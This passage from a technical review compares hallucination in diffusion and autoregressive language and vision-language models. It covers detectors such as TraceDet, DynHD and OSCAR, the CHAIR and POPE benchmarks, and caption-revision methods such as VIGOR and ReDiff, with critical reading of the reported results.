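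The models' low accuracy also limits the comparison. No base model answered more than about 10% of the short questions correctly. Most of the questions concern facts that none of the four models could produce, so they provide little evidence about errors of commitment, which diffusion is supposed to reduce. LongWiki gives such errors more opportunity to occur, but it doesn't record which unsupported claims followed from an earlier one.

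Guo and Tan attribute part of the diffusion models' deficit to snowballing, which they think a mature remasking strategy could stop, but they did not add remasking to test this. The lack of remasking also cannot explain why the diffusion models do worse than the autoregressive ones, since LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 cannot change committed tokens either.

### Faithfulness to tables and documents

Guo and Tan left out intrinsic hallucination because summarising a text or following a document depends on instruction tuning. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf tested it in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) by having models describe selected cells of Wikipedia tables. A separate model estimated whether the table supported, or entailed, each description. The researchers also labelled 30 outputs per model by hand.

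LLaDA was the most faithful by both measures. In the hand-labelled sample, 47% of its descriptions agreed with the table and 10% drifted off the subject. Among the older autoregressive models, GPT-2 drifted in 40% of its descriptions and GPT-Neo in 30%. However, LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, about 68 times as many as this version of GPT-2 and six times as many as GPT-Neo. The advantage of diffusion disappears once the models are closer in size. MDLM, a diffusion model with 0.6 billion parameters, had an entailment score of 0.191, below GPT-2's 0.239 and GPT-Neo's 0.317, at the settings where each model best matched the human descriptions. Merimi and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to diffusion or autoregressive models in general.

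LLaDA's mistakes were often fluent sentences on the right subject with one name exchanged for another, the same kind of error as writing "Paris" for "Warsaw". Fine-tuning LLaDA on the task made this worse. In the hand-labelled sample, faithful descriptions fell to 27%, and 40% contained a substituted name. Adding examples to the prompt also made the descriptions less faithful to the table, even as they became more like the human ones. With five examples instead of none, LLaDA's overlap with the human descriptions nearly doubled, while its entailment score fell from 0.781 to 0.516.

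*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) compares diffusion and autoregressive models as editors of summaries. LLaMA-3-8B summarised the first half of a dialogue, and a trained detector marked doubtful words. Either LLaDA, a diffusion model, or LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive one, then replaced those words after reading the whole dialogue. The draft scored 0.851 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a source supports a text. LLaMA's repairs raised the score to 0.862 and LLaDA's raised it to 0.879. LLaDA also made fewer changes than LLaMA and took about a third of the time.

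The program kept several of LLaDA's candidate repairs and favoured those closest in meaning to the dialogue, while LLaMA had no such selection step. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of the whole editing system, including that selection. When most of a summary is out of date, changing selected words works less well than writing a new one. On news stories in which later reports overturned the earlier ones, LLaDA's edits raised the score from 0.543 to 0.690, but LLaMA-3-8B reached 0.860 by writing a new summary from the full text.

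Retrieved documents could reduce hallucinations in either kind of model by putting missing facts into the prompt. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) develops this approach for diffusion models and warns that untrusted documents could make misinformation more convincing. Models that describe images also have the evidence in their input, and *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that some diffusion models of this kind match or beat autoregressive ones.

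## Experiments in detecting and repairing hallucinations during generation

Several teams have built detectors that identify false answers from the model's predictions at every denoising step. One system, OSCAR, also regenerates the parts of an answer that look doubtful.

### Drafts of the answer during denoising

At each denoising step, a diffusion model's guesses and the tokens already committed form a draft of the whole response. Autoregressive models produce no such draft. The key word of an answer can therefore appear in the drafts long before the program commits it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues report in *CreditDecoding* that models often predict the right token several steps before their confidence is high enough for the program to accept it.

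False answers can show up in the drafts too. Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, give three examples.

- Asked for the most common blood type, which is O, a model produced drafts containing both "A" and "O" and finally answered "A".
- Asked who plays the lead in the BBC comedy *Life's Too Short*, a model named "Hugh Mack" at step 40, "Tom F." at step 43 and Tom Hardy at step 64. The actor is Warwick Davis.
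- Asked for the capital of the United States between 1785 and 1790, which was New York, a model named Philadelphia at step 8 and was still naming it at step 59.

A program that compared the drafts could detect the changes in blood type and actor, then warn the user or try again. It would detect nothing unusual about the answer "Philadelphia", which looks like a factual error the model learned in training.

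### TraceDet and DynHD

TraceDet is a small neural network that learns from answers labelled as correct or hallucinated. Its input is the entropy of the diffusion model's prediction at each position and each step, so it sees how uncertain the model was but not what it wrote. One part of the network chooses which steps to keep, and another estimates from those steps whether the answer is false. Its loss is

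$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \beta \sum_i \left[ p_i \log\frac{p_i}{\tau} + (1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-\tau} \right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the classification error, $p_i$ is the probability of keeping step $i$, and $\tau$ is a target share of steps. The second term is zero when every $p_i$ equals $\tau$, so the network departs from the target only for steps that improve the classification. Chang and colleagues got the best results with targets of 20% to 30%.

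TraceDet was tested on TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining several facts) and CommonsenseQA (which is multiple choice). For the open-ended questions, the language model Qwen3-8B judged each answer, and its judgments served as the labels. It agreed with people on 90% of TriviaQA answers and 84% of HotpotQA answers.

Qian, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *DynHD* that a short answer leaves most of a fixed-length response filled with padding. Their detector discards the padding and reduces each step to the average entropy, the highest entropy, and the average of the few highest values. A second network, trained only on correct answers, predicts how these numbers should change over the steps for a given question, and the detector compares the actual curve with the predicted one. Entropy usually falls smoothly for correct answers but tends to stall or rise again near the end for hallucinated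 ones. GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers, and its labels agreed with human judgments 94% of the time.

Both papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. The table gives averages over the three sets and two response lengths.

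| Detector | Training on labelled answers | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy over all steps | No | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Semantic entropy | No | 55.9% | 62.8% |
| TraceDet | Yes | 72.0% | 80.8% |
| DynHD | Yes | 84.2% | 84.3% |

TraceDet scored 69.1% and 78.4% with all steps, and selecting steps adds only two or three points. Removing the padding contributes much more to DynHD, whose average on LLaDA falls to about 75% when the padding is kept.

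However, the gap between TraceDet and DynHD is uncertain. The DynHD paper's scores for TraceDet are identical to those Chang and colleagues published, although the two teams used different judges and different numbers of test questions. The tests are also small. With 200 questions, half answered incorrectly, an AUROC of 75% has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

Both detectors do worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. When Qian and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on another, DynHD averaged 72.9% and TraceDet 66.3%. A deployed system would face this problem constantly because its users ask many kinds of questions.

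### How much the denoising steps add to the finished text

*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to judge answers from LLaDA and Dream. One version received only the question and the finished answer, while the other also received compressed internal states from the diffusion model's last eight passes.

On TriviaQA, the version that read only the text scored 86.4% for LLaDA's answers and 88.5% for Dream's, compared with 80.1% and 83.4% for TraceDet. Adding the internal states raised AUROC by between 1.7 and 4.6 points across six combinations of model and question set. The denoising process therefore contains some information that the text does not, but the detector can achieve most of its performance from the text alone. Researchers could train a text-only verifier for autoregressive models in the same way.

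The labels may make both versions look better than they are. They count incomplete and irrelevant answers as hallucinations, and a reader can recognise many of those without knowing any facts. The model that produced the labels was also the starting point for the verifier, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge could introduce bias.

Later detectors use other features of the denoising process. *TDGNet* (Hemmat, Torr and colleagues, 2026) represents the attention between tokens as a graph that changes from step to step. *DeMTS* (2026) treats the uncertainty of different parts of the response as a set of time series. Both work without repeated generation but need labelled answers for training.

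Weng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, avoid training altogether. They add up the entropy of each token at the step where the program commits it, and give later steps more weight:

$$\text{TRE} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T} \sum_{i \in C_t} H_t(i)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $C_t$ is the set of positions that the program fills at step $t$, and $H_t(i)$ is the entropy at position $i$. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes another measure that needs only one generation. The measure compares the meaning of the intermediate drafts with that of the final response, and a large shift counts as a sign of uncertainty.

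The weights in TRE reflect when the signal appears. Weng and colleagues found that the entropy of false and correct answers hardly differed in the early steps and diverged sharply near the end. DynHD also learned to rely mostly on the last steps. A single run's entropy is therefore of limited use as an early warning, because the model has already committed most of the response by the time the signal appears.

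### The OSCAR algorithm

*OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that needs no training and looks for disagreement between several runs instead of uncertainty within one. It is based on the idea that some errors depend on the order in which the model fills in the response. If the model commits to "Paris" early, the rest of the sentence adapts to it, while a different order might have led to "Warsaw".

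1. The program generates eight complete responses to the same prompt. Each run, or chain, fills the positions in its own random order.
2. At each position, the program counts the final tokens of the eight chains and computes their entropy.
3. It flags the positions with the highest entropy, up to a fifth of the response. Neighbouring flagged positions form a span, and the program extends each span by two tokens on both sides. It drops spans of fewer than three tokens.
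4. It keeps the response that agrees best with the others and remasks the flagged spans in it, which cover about 19% of the tokens on average.
5. The network refills the spans in eight denoising steps, with the rest of the response fixed. The first step fills the position with the most confident guess, and the other seven use a random order.
6. If a document collection is available, the program searches it with the text of the doubtful span and adds the best passage to the prompt before refilling.

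ReMDM, by comparison, remasks tokens at random, and WINO remasks those with a low probability within a single run.

The cross-chain entropy at position $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_v \hat p_i(v) \log_2 \hat p_i(v)$$

where $\hat p_i(v)$ is the share of chains that end with token $v$ at that position. Suppose that five chains give Marie Curie's birthplace as "Warsaw", two give "Paris" and one gives "Kraków". The shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, so the entropy in bits is

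$$0.625 \times 0.678 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.125 \times 3 = 0.424 + 0.5 + 0.375 \approx 1.30$$

The entropy is 0 bits if all eight chains agree and 3 bits if all eight differ. It measures only disagreement, so a seven-to-one split between "Warsaw" and "Paris" gives 0.54 bits whichever answer has the majority.

Chains can also produce different tokens while agreeing on the facts. If one chain produces "She was born in Warsaw" and another "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the responses differ at almost every position because the extra word shifts everything after it. Shah and colleagues treat every position where the chains disagree as factually uncertain, an approach that is safest for short answers with a predictable form.

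Shah and colleagues describe OSCAR as catching errors before they spread, but the algorithm computes entropy from the final tokens, after all eight chains have finished and any error has already influenced the text around it. This is closer to generating eight drafts and editing one than to stopping an error as it forms. In a separate analysis of intermediate steps, Shah and colleagues found that disagreement among chains on factual questions peaks early and persists. Weng and colleagues found a late signal, but they measured uncertainty within a single run, so both results can be right.

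### Question-answering results

The main test on LLaDA-8B used 500 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CommonsenseQA. The score is F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. If the reference is "Warsaw" and the model answers "Warsaw Poland", half of the answer's words are correct and it contains the whole reference, so F1 is 67%. The table gives the average F1 over the three datasets.

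| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 62.9 |
| Choosing the chain that agrees best with the others | 62.9 |
| Remasking random spans | 62.8 |
| Majority vote at each position | 65.1 |
| Finding uncertain spans, with untargeted correction | 65.4 |
| OSCAR | 69.0 |

Remasking random spans did not help, so the benefit depends on choosing the right spans. The majority vote is the most useful comparison because it also needs eight chains, and OSCAR beats it by 3.9 points. But the vote is taken separately at each position, which can combine parts of incompatible answers, such as "New Angeles". The comparison does not include a vote on whole answers.

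The average understates the effect on open questions because OSCAR made no difference on CommonsenseQA. F1 rose from 58.2 to 68.9 on TriviaQA and from 45.2 to 52.7 on HotpotQA. The paper's conclusion gives a gain of 8.3 points for LLaDA and Dream together, but its detailed results give an average gain of 6.0 points with CommonsenseQA and 9.1 without it.

None of this improvement came from retrieved evidence. A separate comparison on TriviaQA and HotpotQA shows that the F1 of 69.0 matches that of OSCAR without retrieval.

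| Method | F1 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.7 |
| Retrieval for the whole question | 53.5 |
| OSCAR without retrieval | 60.8 |
| OSCAR with retrieval for the whole question | 62.4 |
| OSCAR with retrieval for each uncertain span | 64.2 |

OSCAR gains 9.1 points without retrieval, and retrieval for each span adds another 3.4. Ordinary retrieval adds only 1.8 points, which is surprising because the answers to most of the questions are in Wikipedia. The program used only one passage of 256 tokens, so a better search might have changed the ranking.

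The gain depends heavily on how the program refills the spans. When it used the usual confidence order for all eight steps, F1 fell to 61.8, below the score with no correction. A random order for every step gave 64.6. The drop with confidence order resembles the WINO experiments, where the network usually restored the token that the program had just removed. Shah and colleagues do not describe using a separate set of questions to choose the refilling order, the number of chains or the share of positions to flag, so the score of 69.0 may partly reflect tuning on the test questions.

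An independent test found a much smaller effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, ran OSCAR on 122 questions from TruthfulQA and had a language model judge the answers. The share of truthful answers rose from 49.2% to 51.2% with LLaDA and to 51.8% with Dream, a gain of two or three questions that could easily be chance. Their setup may have put OSCAR at a disadvantage because it generated text in blocks of four tokens, which leaves little room for the filling order to vary.

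Their proposed method changes the network's internal states rather than the tokens. At each step, a small trained network uses the previous draft to compute an adjustment to those states. The strength of the adjustment depends on the step and on how uncertain the draft was. The method raised the share of truthful answers to 57.4% with LLaDA and 58.2% with Dream. Unlike OSCAR, it was trained on 572 questions from the same benchmark, with their correct answers.

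### Hallucinated spans on RAGTruth

RAGTruth tests faithfulness to a supplied source, so it measures intrinsic hallucination. It consists of answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data in which people marked the unsupported passages. Shah and colleagues report that OSCAR reduced LLaDA's hallucinated spans by 38.4% in answers, 41.2% in summaries and 43.7% in data descriptions. They do not separate results with and without additional retrieval, but every prompt includes the source text, so the evidence is available to the network when it refills a span.

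Uncertain positions were more likely to be hallucinated. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy contained 67.3% of the hallucinated positions, compared with 47.8% when TraceDet ranked the positions and 20% for random choice. However, AUROC on RAGTruth was only 63.9%, far below the scores on short questions.

The paper does not fully explain these results. RAGTruth's annotators marked passages in text by other language models, and Shah and colleagues do not explain how they applied those marks to LLaDA's text. They describe a sample of 500 examples but report results for 1,788. With eight chains, FactScore, the share of individual claims that the evidence supports, rises by 0.072 in one table and by 0.148 in another. With 16 chains, it rises by only 0.048. Because the paper does not explain the labels clearly, the reduction of about 40% is weaker evidence than the question-answering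 scores.

### Detection scores under two sets of labels

An AUROC depends on which answers count as false. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it has the same wording as a reference, so "the city of Warsaw" fails when the reference is "Warsaw". GPT-4o, used as a judge, accepts both. OSCAR's average AUROC on LLaDA is 76.4% when answers are labeled by exact match and 86.5% when GPT-4o labels them.

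Shah and colleagues conclude that OSCAR surpasses trained detectors because it scored 86.5% and DynHD scored 84.2%. But the 86.5% comes from the full system, after it has corrected the answers and the judge has relabelled them. The entropy alone, before any correction, scores 82.7%, which is slightly less than DynHD but still impressive for a method with no training. Shah and colleagues also state that the trained detectors used exact-match labels, whereas Qian and colleagues had used labels from GPT-4o-mini.

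Shah and colleagues attribute the lack of corrections on CommonsenseQA to the chains agreeing on nearly every answer, with an entropy close to zero. That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC they report there, which is 83.4% with the judge and 79.4% by exact match. If the chains nearly always agreed, correct and wrong answers should get almost the same score, and AUROC should be close to 50%.

### Wrong answers on which all chains agree

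Disagreement between chains cannot reveal an error that every chain makes. Shah and colleagues report that such errors account for 15.5% of hallucinated positions on TriviaQA, 20.0% on HotpotQA and 9.0% on RAGTruth.

The totals behind these percentages appear to count whole answers, not positions. LLaDA answered 51.0% of the 500 TriviaQA questions correctly by exact match, which leaves 245 wrong answers, and the paper lists the same number of hallucinated positions. The totals for HotpotQA and RAGTruth also match. So all chains agreed on the error in 38 of 245 wrong answers on TriviaQA and 63 of 315 on HotpotQA.

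Shah and colleagues regard these as gaps in the model's knowledge that require retrieved documents to fill. But OSCAR is designed to retrieve documents only for flagged spans. If all eight chains write "Paris", OSCAR doesn't flag the word or search for evidence about it.

Most of the other wrong answers also stayed wrong. The table combines the agreement figures with the number of answers that OSCAR corrected without retrieval.

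| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before correction | 245 | 315 |
| All chains agree on the error | 38 | 63 |
| Chains disagree | 207 | 252 |
| Corrected by OSCAR | 57 | 34 |
| Correct answers made wrong | 5 | 1 |

OSCAR rarely damaged a correct answer, but of the wrong answers on which chains disagreed, it fixed only about 28% on TriviaQA and 13% on HotpotQA. Exact match may miss a few corrections that were worded differently. An error that depends on the filling order should be fairly easy to repair, because the model can produce the right answer under another order. The many failures therefore suggest that chains often disagree because the model does not know the answer and guesses differently each time. Disagreement would then be a good reason to decline to answer or to search for evidence, even where regenerating the span from the same knowledge does not help.

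### Repeated sampling in autoregressive models

Shah and colleagues write that autoregressive models lack a signal of this kind. The claim is partly correct, because these models cannot vary the order in which they fill positions. However, they can answer the same question several times with random sampling, and a program can measure how much the answers disagree.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, does this by meaning. The program samples several answers, and a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. In the discrete version, which *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes as suited to models whose internal probabilities are hidden, the uncertainty is

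$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{k} \frac{|C_k|}{N} \log_2 \frac{|C_k|}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers and $|C_k|$ is the number in group $k$. If an autoregressive model names Warsaw in five of eight answers, Paris in two and Kraków in one, its semantic entropy is 1.30 bits, the same as in the OSCAR example. Differences in wording do not affect the result as long as the grouping works. A drawback is that the entropy applies to whole answers, so a long text has to be split into claims before the program can locate an error.

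Shah and colleagues object that independent samples mix factual uncertainty with sampling randomness, while random filling orders isolate errors that depend on order. In their test on LLaDA, comparing eight independent samples gave an AUROC of 57.7%, and OSCAR scored 76.4% by exact match. But scores for repeated sampling vary widely between papers, even for the same model and questions. The next table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy on LLaDA-8B.

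| Study | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shah and colleagues, own run | 54.7% | 52.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 81.0% | 87.8% |

The teams used different labels and generation settings, so their numbers can't be used to tell which run was best. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, semantic entropy did slightly better than TraceDet on TriviaQA with LLaDA and slightly worse with Dream. OSCAR's large advantage over repeated sampling may therefore depend on an unusually weak version of that baseline.

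OSCAR also requires as much computation as repeated sampling. Its eight chains take about eight times the computation of ordinary decoding, but only 1.3 times as long because the hardware processes them together. Peak memory rises from 19.2 to 32.1 gigabytes. A server can also process eight samples from an autoregressive model together. Semantic entropy also needs a model that compares meanings, as *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

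Detectors that need only one generation have a clearer practical advantage because they take less time. For 100 answers from LLaDA, Chang and colleagues measured about 148 seconds with TraceDet and 801 seconds with semantic entropy based on ten samples. Some detectors for autoregressive models also need little compute because they use the probabilities or internal states from a single run.

Autoregressive systems can also repair their answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list RARR and Chain-of-Verification among existing methods, and both check a finished answer and then revise it. A diffusion model can refill a few words in place, which may use fewer tokens and leave the correct parts unchanged, but refilling does not provide better evidence about which parts are wrong.

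Shah and colleagues tested only LLaDA and Dream and ran no autoregressive baseline. A fair comparison would give Dream and Qwen2.5 the same questions, eight generations each, and the same retrieved passages. Dream would use OSCAR, while Qwen2.5 would use semantic entropy to find doubtful answers and then rewrite them. Without such a test, OSCAR's results support using several drafts to find and repair errors in diffusion models, but they don't show that diffusion is necessary.

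## Evidence from models that describe images

A vision-language model takes an image as part of its prompt. The image contains the facts needed to describe it, so a program can count invented objects without testing what the model learned in training. For example, a caption that mentions a dog is wrong if the picture has no dog. In the text-only comparisons, by contrast, LLaDA may have given more wrong answers because it was trained on fewer facts. Training still matters for image descriptions, because it determines how well the model recognises what the image shows.

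### CHAIR and POPE

CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with those that annotators marked in the picture. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{absent objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose one caption names a table, a cup, a knife and a dog, but the image has no dog, and a second caption correctly names six objects. CHAIR_I is 10% because one of the ten named objects is absent, and CHAIR_S is 50% because one of the two captions names an absent object. CHAIR ignores wrong colours, numbers and actions, and a model can improve its score by naming fewer objects.

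POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", and half of the objects in the questions are absent from the image. The absent objects are chosen either at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from objects that usually appear alongside those in the image. The last kind can lead a model to guess from the scene, for example by answering that there is a fork on a dining table when there isn't one.

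### Six diffusion models on 500 images

In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas gave six diffusion models and four autoregressive models the same 500 photographs and the prompt "Describe the image." Captions could have up to 128 tokens, and the diffusion models used 128 denoising steps, about one per token. They used GPT-4o-mini to check each caption for bad grammar, repetition, incoherence and unnatural phrasing, but no human annotators validated its judgments.

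| Model | Type | CHAIR_I | CHAIR_S | Words per caption | Captions with language errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-VL | Diffusion | 11.69% | 23.21% | 76 | 1.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | Autoregressive | 12.63% | 27.96% | 84 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Autoregressive | 13.99% | 30.35% | 98 | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-Next | Autoregressive | 14.50% | 30.14% | 99 | 2.6% |
| LaViDa-Dream | Diffusion | 15.13% | 29.67% | 93 | 13.0% |
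| LLaDA-V | Diffusion | 15.57% | 30.71% | 108 | 8.2% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA | Diffusion | 18.43% | 30.91% | 109 | 3.0% |
| Dimple | Diffusion | 19.59% | 34.49% | 99 | 13.8% |
| MMaDA | Diffusion | 19.75% | 39.35% | 64 | 1.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Autoregressive | 26.62% | 57.52% | 87 | 0.8% |

Dream-VL, which is built on Dream-7B, had the lowest rate of all. This may partly reflect brevity, since its captions were 22% shorter than Qwen2.5-VL's. A given model does seem to hallucinate more in longer captions. *VIGOR* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaDA-V's CHAIR_I rose from 22.1% with captions of 64 tokens to 31.0% with 512. Atabuzzaman and Thomas argue that length does not explain the results, because MMaDA wrote the shortest captions of the six diffusion models and had the highest rate. But MMaDA's result shows only that a weak model can invent objects even in short captions, not that length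 has no effect.

On POPE, Dream-VL was 0.6 to 2.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL across the three sets of questions, but less accurate than InternVL2.5 on all three. Most of the diffusion models answered "yes" too rarely, while older autoregressive models such as LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" almost every time. This difference probably has more to do with the models' age than with how they generate text, since Qwen2.5-VL, a newer autoregressive model, answered "yes" even less often than most of the diffusion models.

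### What each comparison controls for

Three kinds of comparison in the study come progressively closer to isolating the effect of diffusion.

| Comparison | Held constant | Still different | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-VL and Qwen2.5-VL | Origin of the language model | Image training, objective, decoding | 11.69% and 13.99% |
| Dimple and LLaVA-Next | Image training data | Language model, objective, decoding | 19.59% and 14.50% |
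| Dimple, by diffusion and left to right | All weights | Order of writing | 19.59% and 16.23% |
| LaViDa-LLaDA, by diffusion and left to right | All weights | Order of writing | 18.43% and 17.50% |

Dream-VL and Qwen2.5-VL both descend from the language model Qwen2.5, but they were trained separately to describe images. Their scores show that a diffusion model can match good autoregressive models on this task, but not that diffusion was responsible for the result.

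Dimple and LLaVA-Next were trained on the same images and captions, so that data cannot explain Dimple's higher hallucination rate. However, only Dimple started from a Qwen model. The 128-token limit also cut off 69% of LLaVA-Next's captions, which may have reduced its errors. On POPE, the two models' published results for randomly chosen objects are identical on all five measures, which may be a copying error. Dimple was two points less accurate on the other two POPE sets.

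The last comparison best isolates the effect of writing order. Atabuzzaman and Thomas made Dimple write its captions from left to right, one token per step, without retraining it. Its language errors fell from 13.8% to 2.0%, and its CHAIR_I fell by 3.4 points, about two thirds of the gap between Dimple and LLaVA-Next. Dimple's usual method also wrote about one token per step, so errors from parallel decoding cannot explain the difference.

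Dimple may be an unusually favourable case for left-to-right writing because its developers trained it autoregressively before switching to diffusion (*Dimple*, 2025). LaViDa-LLaDA's language model had no autoregressive phase in pretraining, and writing left to right lowered its hallucination rate by only 0.9 points. Atabuzzaman and Thomas conclude that writing order governs fluency but barely affects hallucination. That fits LaViDa-LLaDA better than Dimple, which invented about a sixth fewer objects when writing left to right.

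Halving the number of steps made the models commit about two tokens at a time. LaViDa-LLaDA's language errors jumped from 3.0% to 87.6% of captions, while its CHAIR_I rose only from 18.43% to 18.87%. Dream-VL's language errors rose from 1.2% to 43.8%. Its CHAIR_I fell to 10.06%, but its captions also shrank to 56 words. Parallel decoding badly damaged the grammar without adding many invented objects. It might still have attached true details to the wrong objects, such as one player's red shirt to another, which CHAIR would not count.

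### Preferences formed before commitment

Two LaViDa models committed invented objects to their captions 22 to 26 steps later on average than real objects, and with lower confidence. In one living-room caption, the confidence rule deferred a nonexistent vase and clock to steps 126 and 127 of 128, but the added context did not prevent the errors. The step at which an object entered the caption only moderately distinguished invented objects from real ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 in one model and 0.67 in the other.

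In *Before the Token Commits*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested five diffusion models on 7,000 questions. Their benchmark, DynaHall, asks yes-or-no questions about objects, counts, attributes and relations, such as whether a man is holding a cap. To see what happens before a model writes its answer, they recorded at each step which answer had the higher probability while its position was still masked.

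In 77% to 97% of cases where a model's final answer was a wrong "yes", depending on the model, "yes" was already ahead when 80% of the response was still masked. Of the runs that favoured a wrong answer at any point, only 9% to 28% ended with the right one. Correct answers also formed early, so an early preference does not by itself indicate an error. In free captions, 78% of invented objects were the model's stable first choice before it wrote them, typically two steps earlier.

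Atabuzzaman and Thomas found an extreme case in multiple-choice questions about bird species. When the correct option was shorter than the others, LaViDa-LLaDA chose it only 6.4% of the time. Its first prediction matched its final answer on 97.3% of these questions, so the denoising steps almost never corrected its preference for long options.

Many of these look like errors of knowledge or, in this case, perception. The model gives the false word a higher probability than the true one before the program has committed to any words, so hiding the word and predicting it again would probably produce the same word. Autoregressive models have similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B, like the diffusion models, did well on objects but much worse on counts and relations.

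### Committing the words that depend on the image first

Although the early preference is often wrong, the order of commitment can still matter. Chen and colleagues argue that models commit some words too soon because the surrounding text makes them likely, and that these words then mislead the rest of the caption. Their method, VIGOR, runs the network twice per step, once with the image and once without it. If $c$ is the probability of the likeliest token with the image and $c'$ is the probability of the same token without it, the program ranks positions by

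$$(c - c') + \log\frac{c}{c'}$$

For example, if "fork" has a probability of 0.8 with the image and 0.7 without it, its score is 0.1 + 0.13 = 0.23. If "cup" has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, its score is 0.5 + 1.79 = 2.29. Ordinary decoding would commit "fork" first, but VIGOR commits "cup".

With captions of 64 tokens, VIGOR lowered CHAIR_I from 22.1% to 18.8% for LLaDA-V and from 24.5% to 14.4% for Lumina-DiMOO, another diffusion model. On a separate benchmark, both models also mentioned more of the objects that were present, so they weren't simply describing less. VIGOR never changes a committed token. Its gains come from better deferral, and decoding takes roughly twice as long. It also doesn't correct recognition errors, such as a caption that gave a tennis player the wrong gender.

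### Training a model to revise its captions

ReDiff, by contrast, does revise committed tokens. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Denoising to Refining*, trained it from LLaDA-V in two stages.

1. The first stage used 260,000 pairs of images and texts. The training program masked part of each caption and damaged some of the remaining words, either by swapping in random tokens or by using captions in which people had planted false details. The network learned to restore the original.
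2. In the second stage, the model wrote its own drafts, some of them in very few steps to provoke mistakes. OpenAI's o4-mini corrected about 10,000 of these with the image and a reference caption in front of it. The network then learned to turn the faulty passages into the corrected ones.

ProSeCo similarly uses a model's own drafts for text, but without an outside model to correct them. When ReDiff writes a caption, each step fills some masks and replaces every visible token with the network's latest prediction. At step 28 of 32 in one caption, ReDiff changed "a tall green plant" to "a small green plant", which matched the picture.

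Ji and colleagues did not use CHAIR or POPE. Their closest measure is the CapMAS factuality score, for which GPT-4o checks the individual claims in a caption. Coverage measures how much of the picture the caption describes. The results below are for one token per step.

| Model | Factuality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-V | 61.06 | 49.22 |
| LLaDA-V with ordinary training on the same data | 59.68 | 54.15 |
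| First stage of ReDiff only | 58.04 | 51.73 |
| Second stage only | 59.49 | 53.44 |
| ReDiff, both stages | 63.29 | 55.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, autoregressive | 82.73 | 57.32 |

ReDiff scored 2.2 points higher in factuality than LLaDA-V and 3.6 points higher than the version with ordinary training, which is the fairer baseline. The first stage, in which the model learned to fix planted errors, lowered the score by three points on its own. After both stages, ReDiff was still more than 19 points behind Qwen2.5-VL. After a second round of corrected drafts, factuality fell to 62.24.

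These scores do not show how much of the gain came from revision during decoding. Training on drafts can also improve a model's first guesses, as it did in ProSeCo, and o4-mini's corrections may have taught ReDiff more about images. Ji and colleagues include sample captions written with revision switched off, which contain repeated words and broken sentences, but report no factuality score for that setting.

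ReDiff's advantage over LLaDA-V disappeared at two tokens per step, where ReDiff scored 60.95 and LLaDA-V 61.10. At eight tokens per step, the model with ordinary training had the highest factuality of the three, at 67.79, although its captions were chaotic. Ji and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can extract fewer checkable claims from garbled text, which inflates the share that are correct. On overall caption quality at that speed, ReDiff scored 67.44 and the ordinary model 46.38. In fast generation, revision preserved the quality of the language far more clearly than it improved factual accuracy.

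### Looking at the image again

*When Diffusion Language Models Hesitate* (ICML 2026) presents Visual-Guided Refinement, a method that tries to correct captions by rechecking the image. Its premise is that the model's confidence in a correct word rises smoothly during denoising, while its confidence in an invented word fluctuates. The method marks spans where confidence fluctuates strongly, extracts the relevant visual evidence, then remasks the spans and fills them again. OSCAR works similarly for text, but it finds doubtful spans by comparing several runs and has to search for its evidence.

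The paper's abstract reports significantly fewer hallucinations and more detail than other diffusion models of this kind, but names no baseline and gives no figures. The detector is a likely weakness, because most wrong answers in the DynaHall tests were the model's top choice from an early step onward, and a word can stay the top choice with little fluctuation in its confidence. The method could therefore help most with objects the model is unsure about, and least with those it has confidently misidentified.

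### Captions and text-only facts

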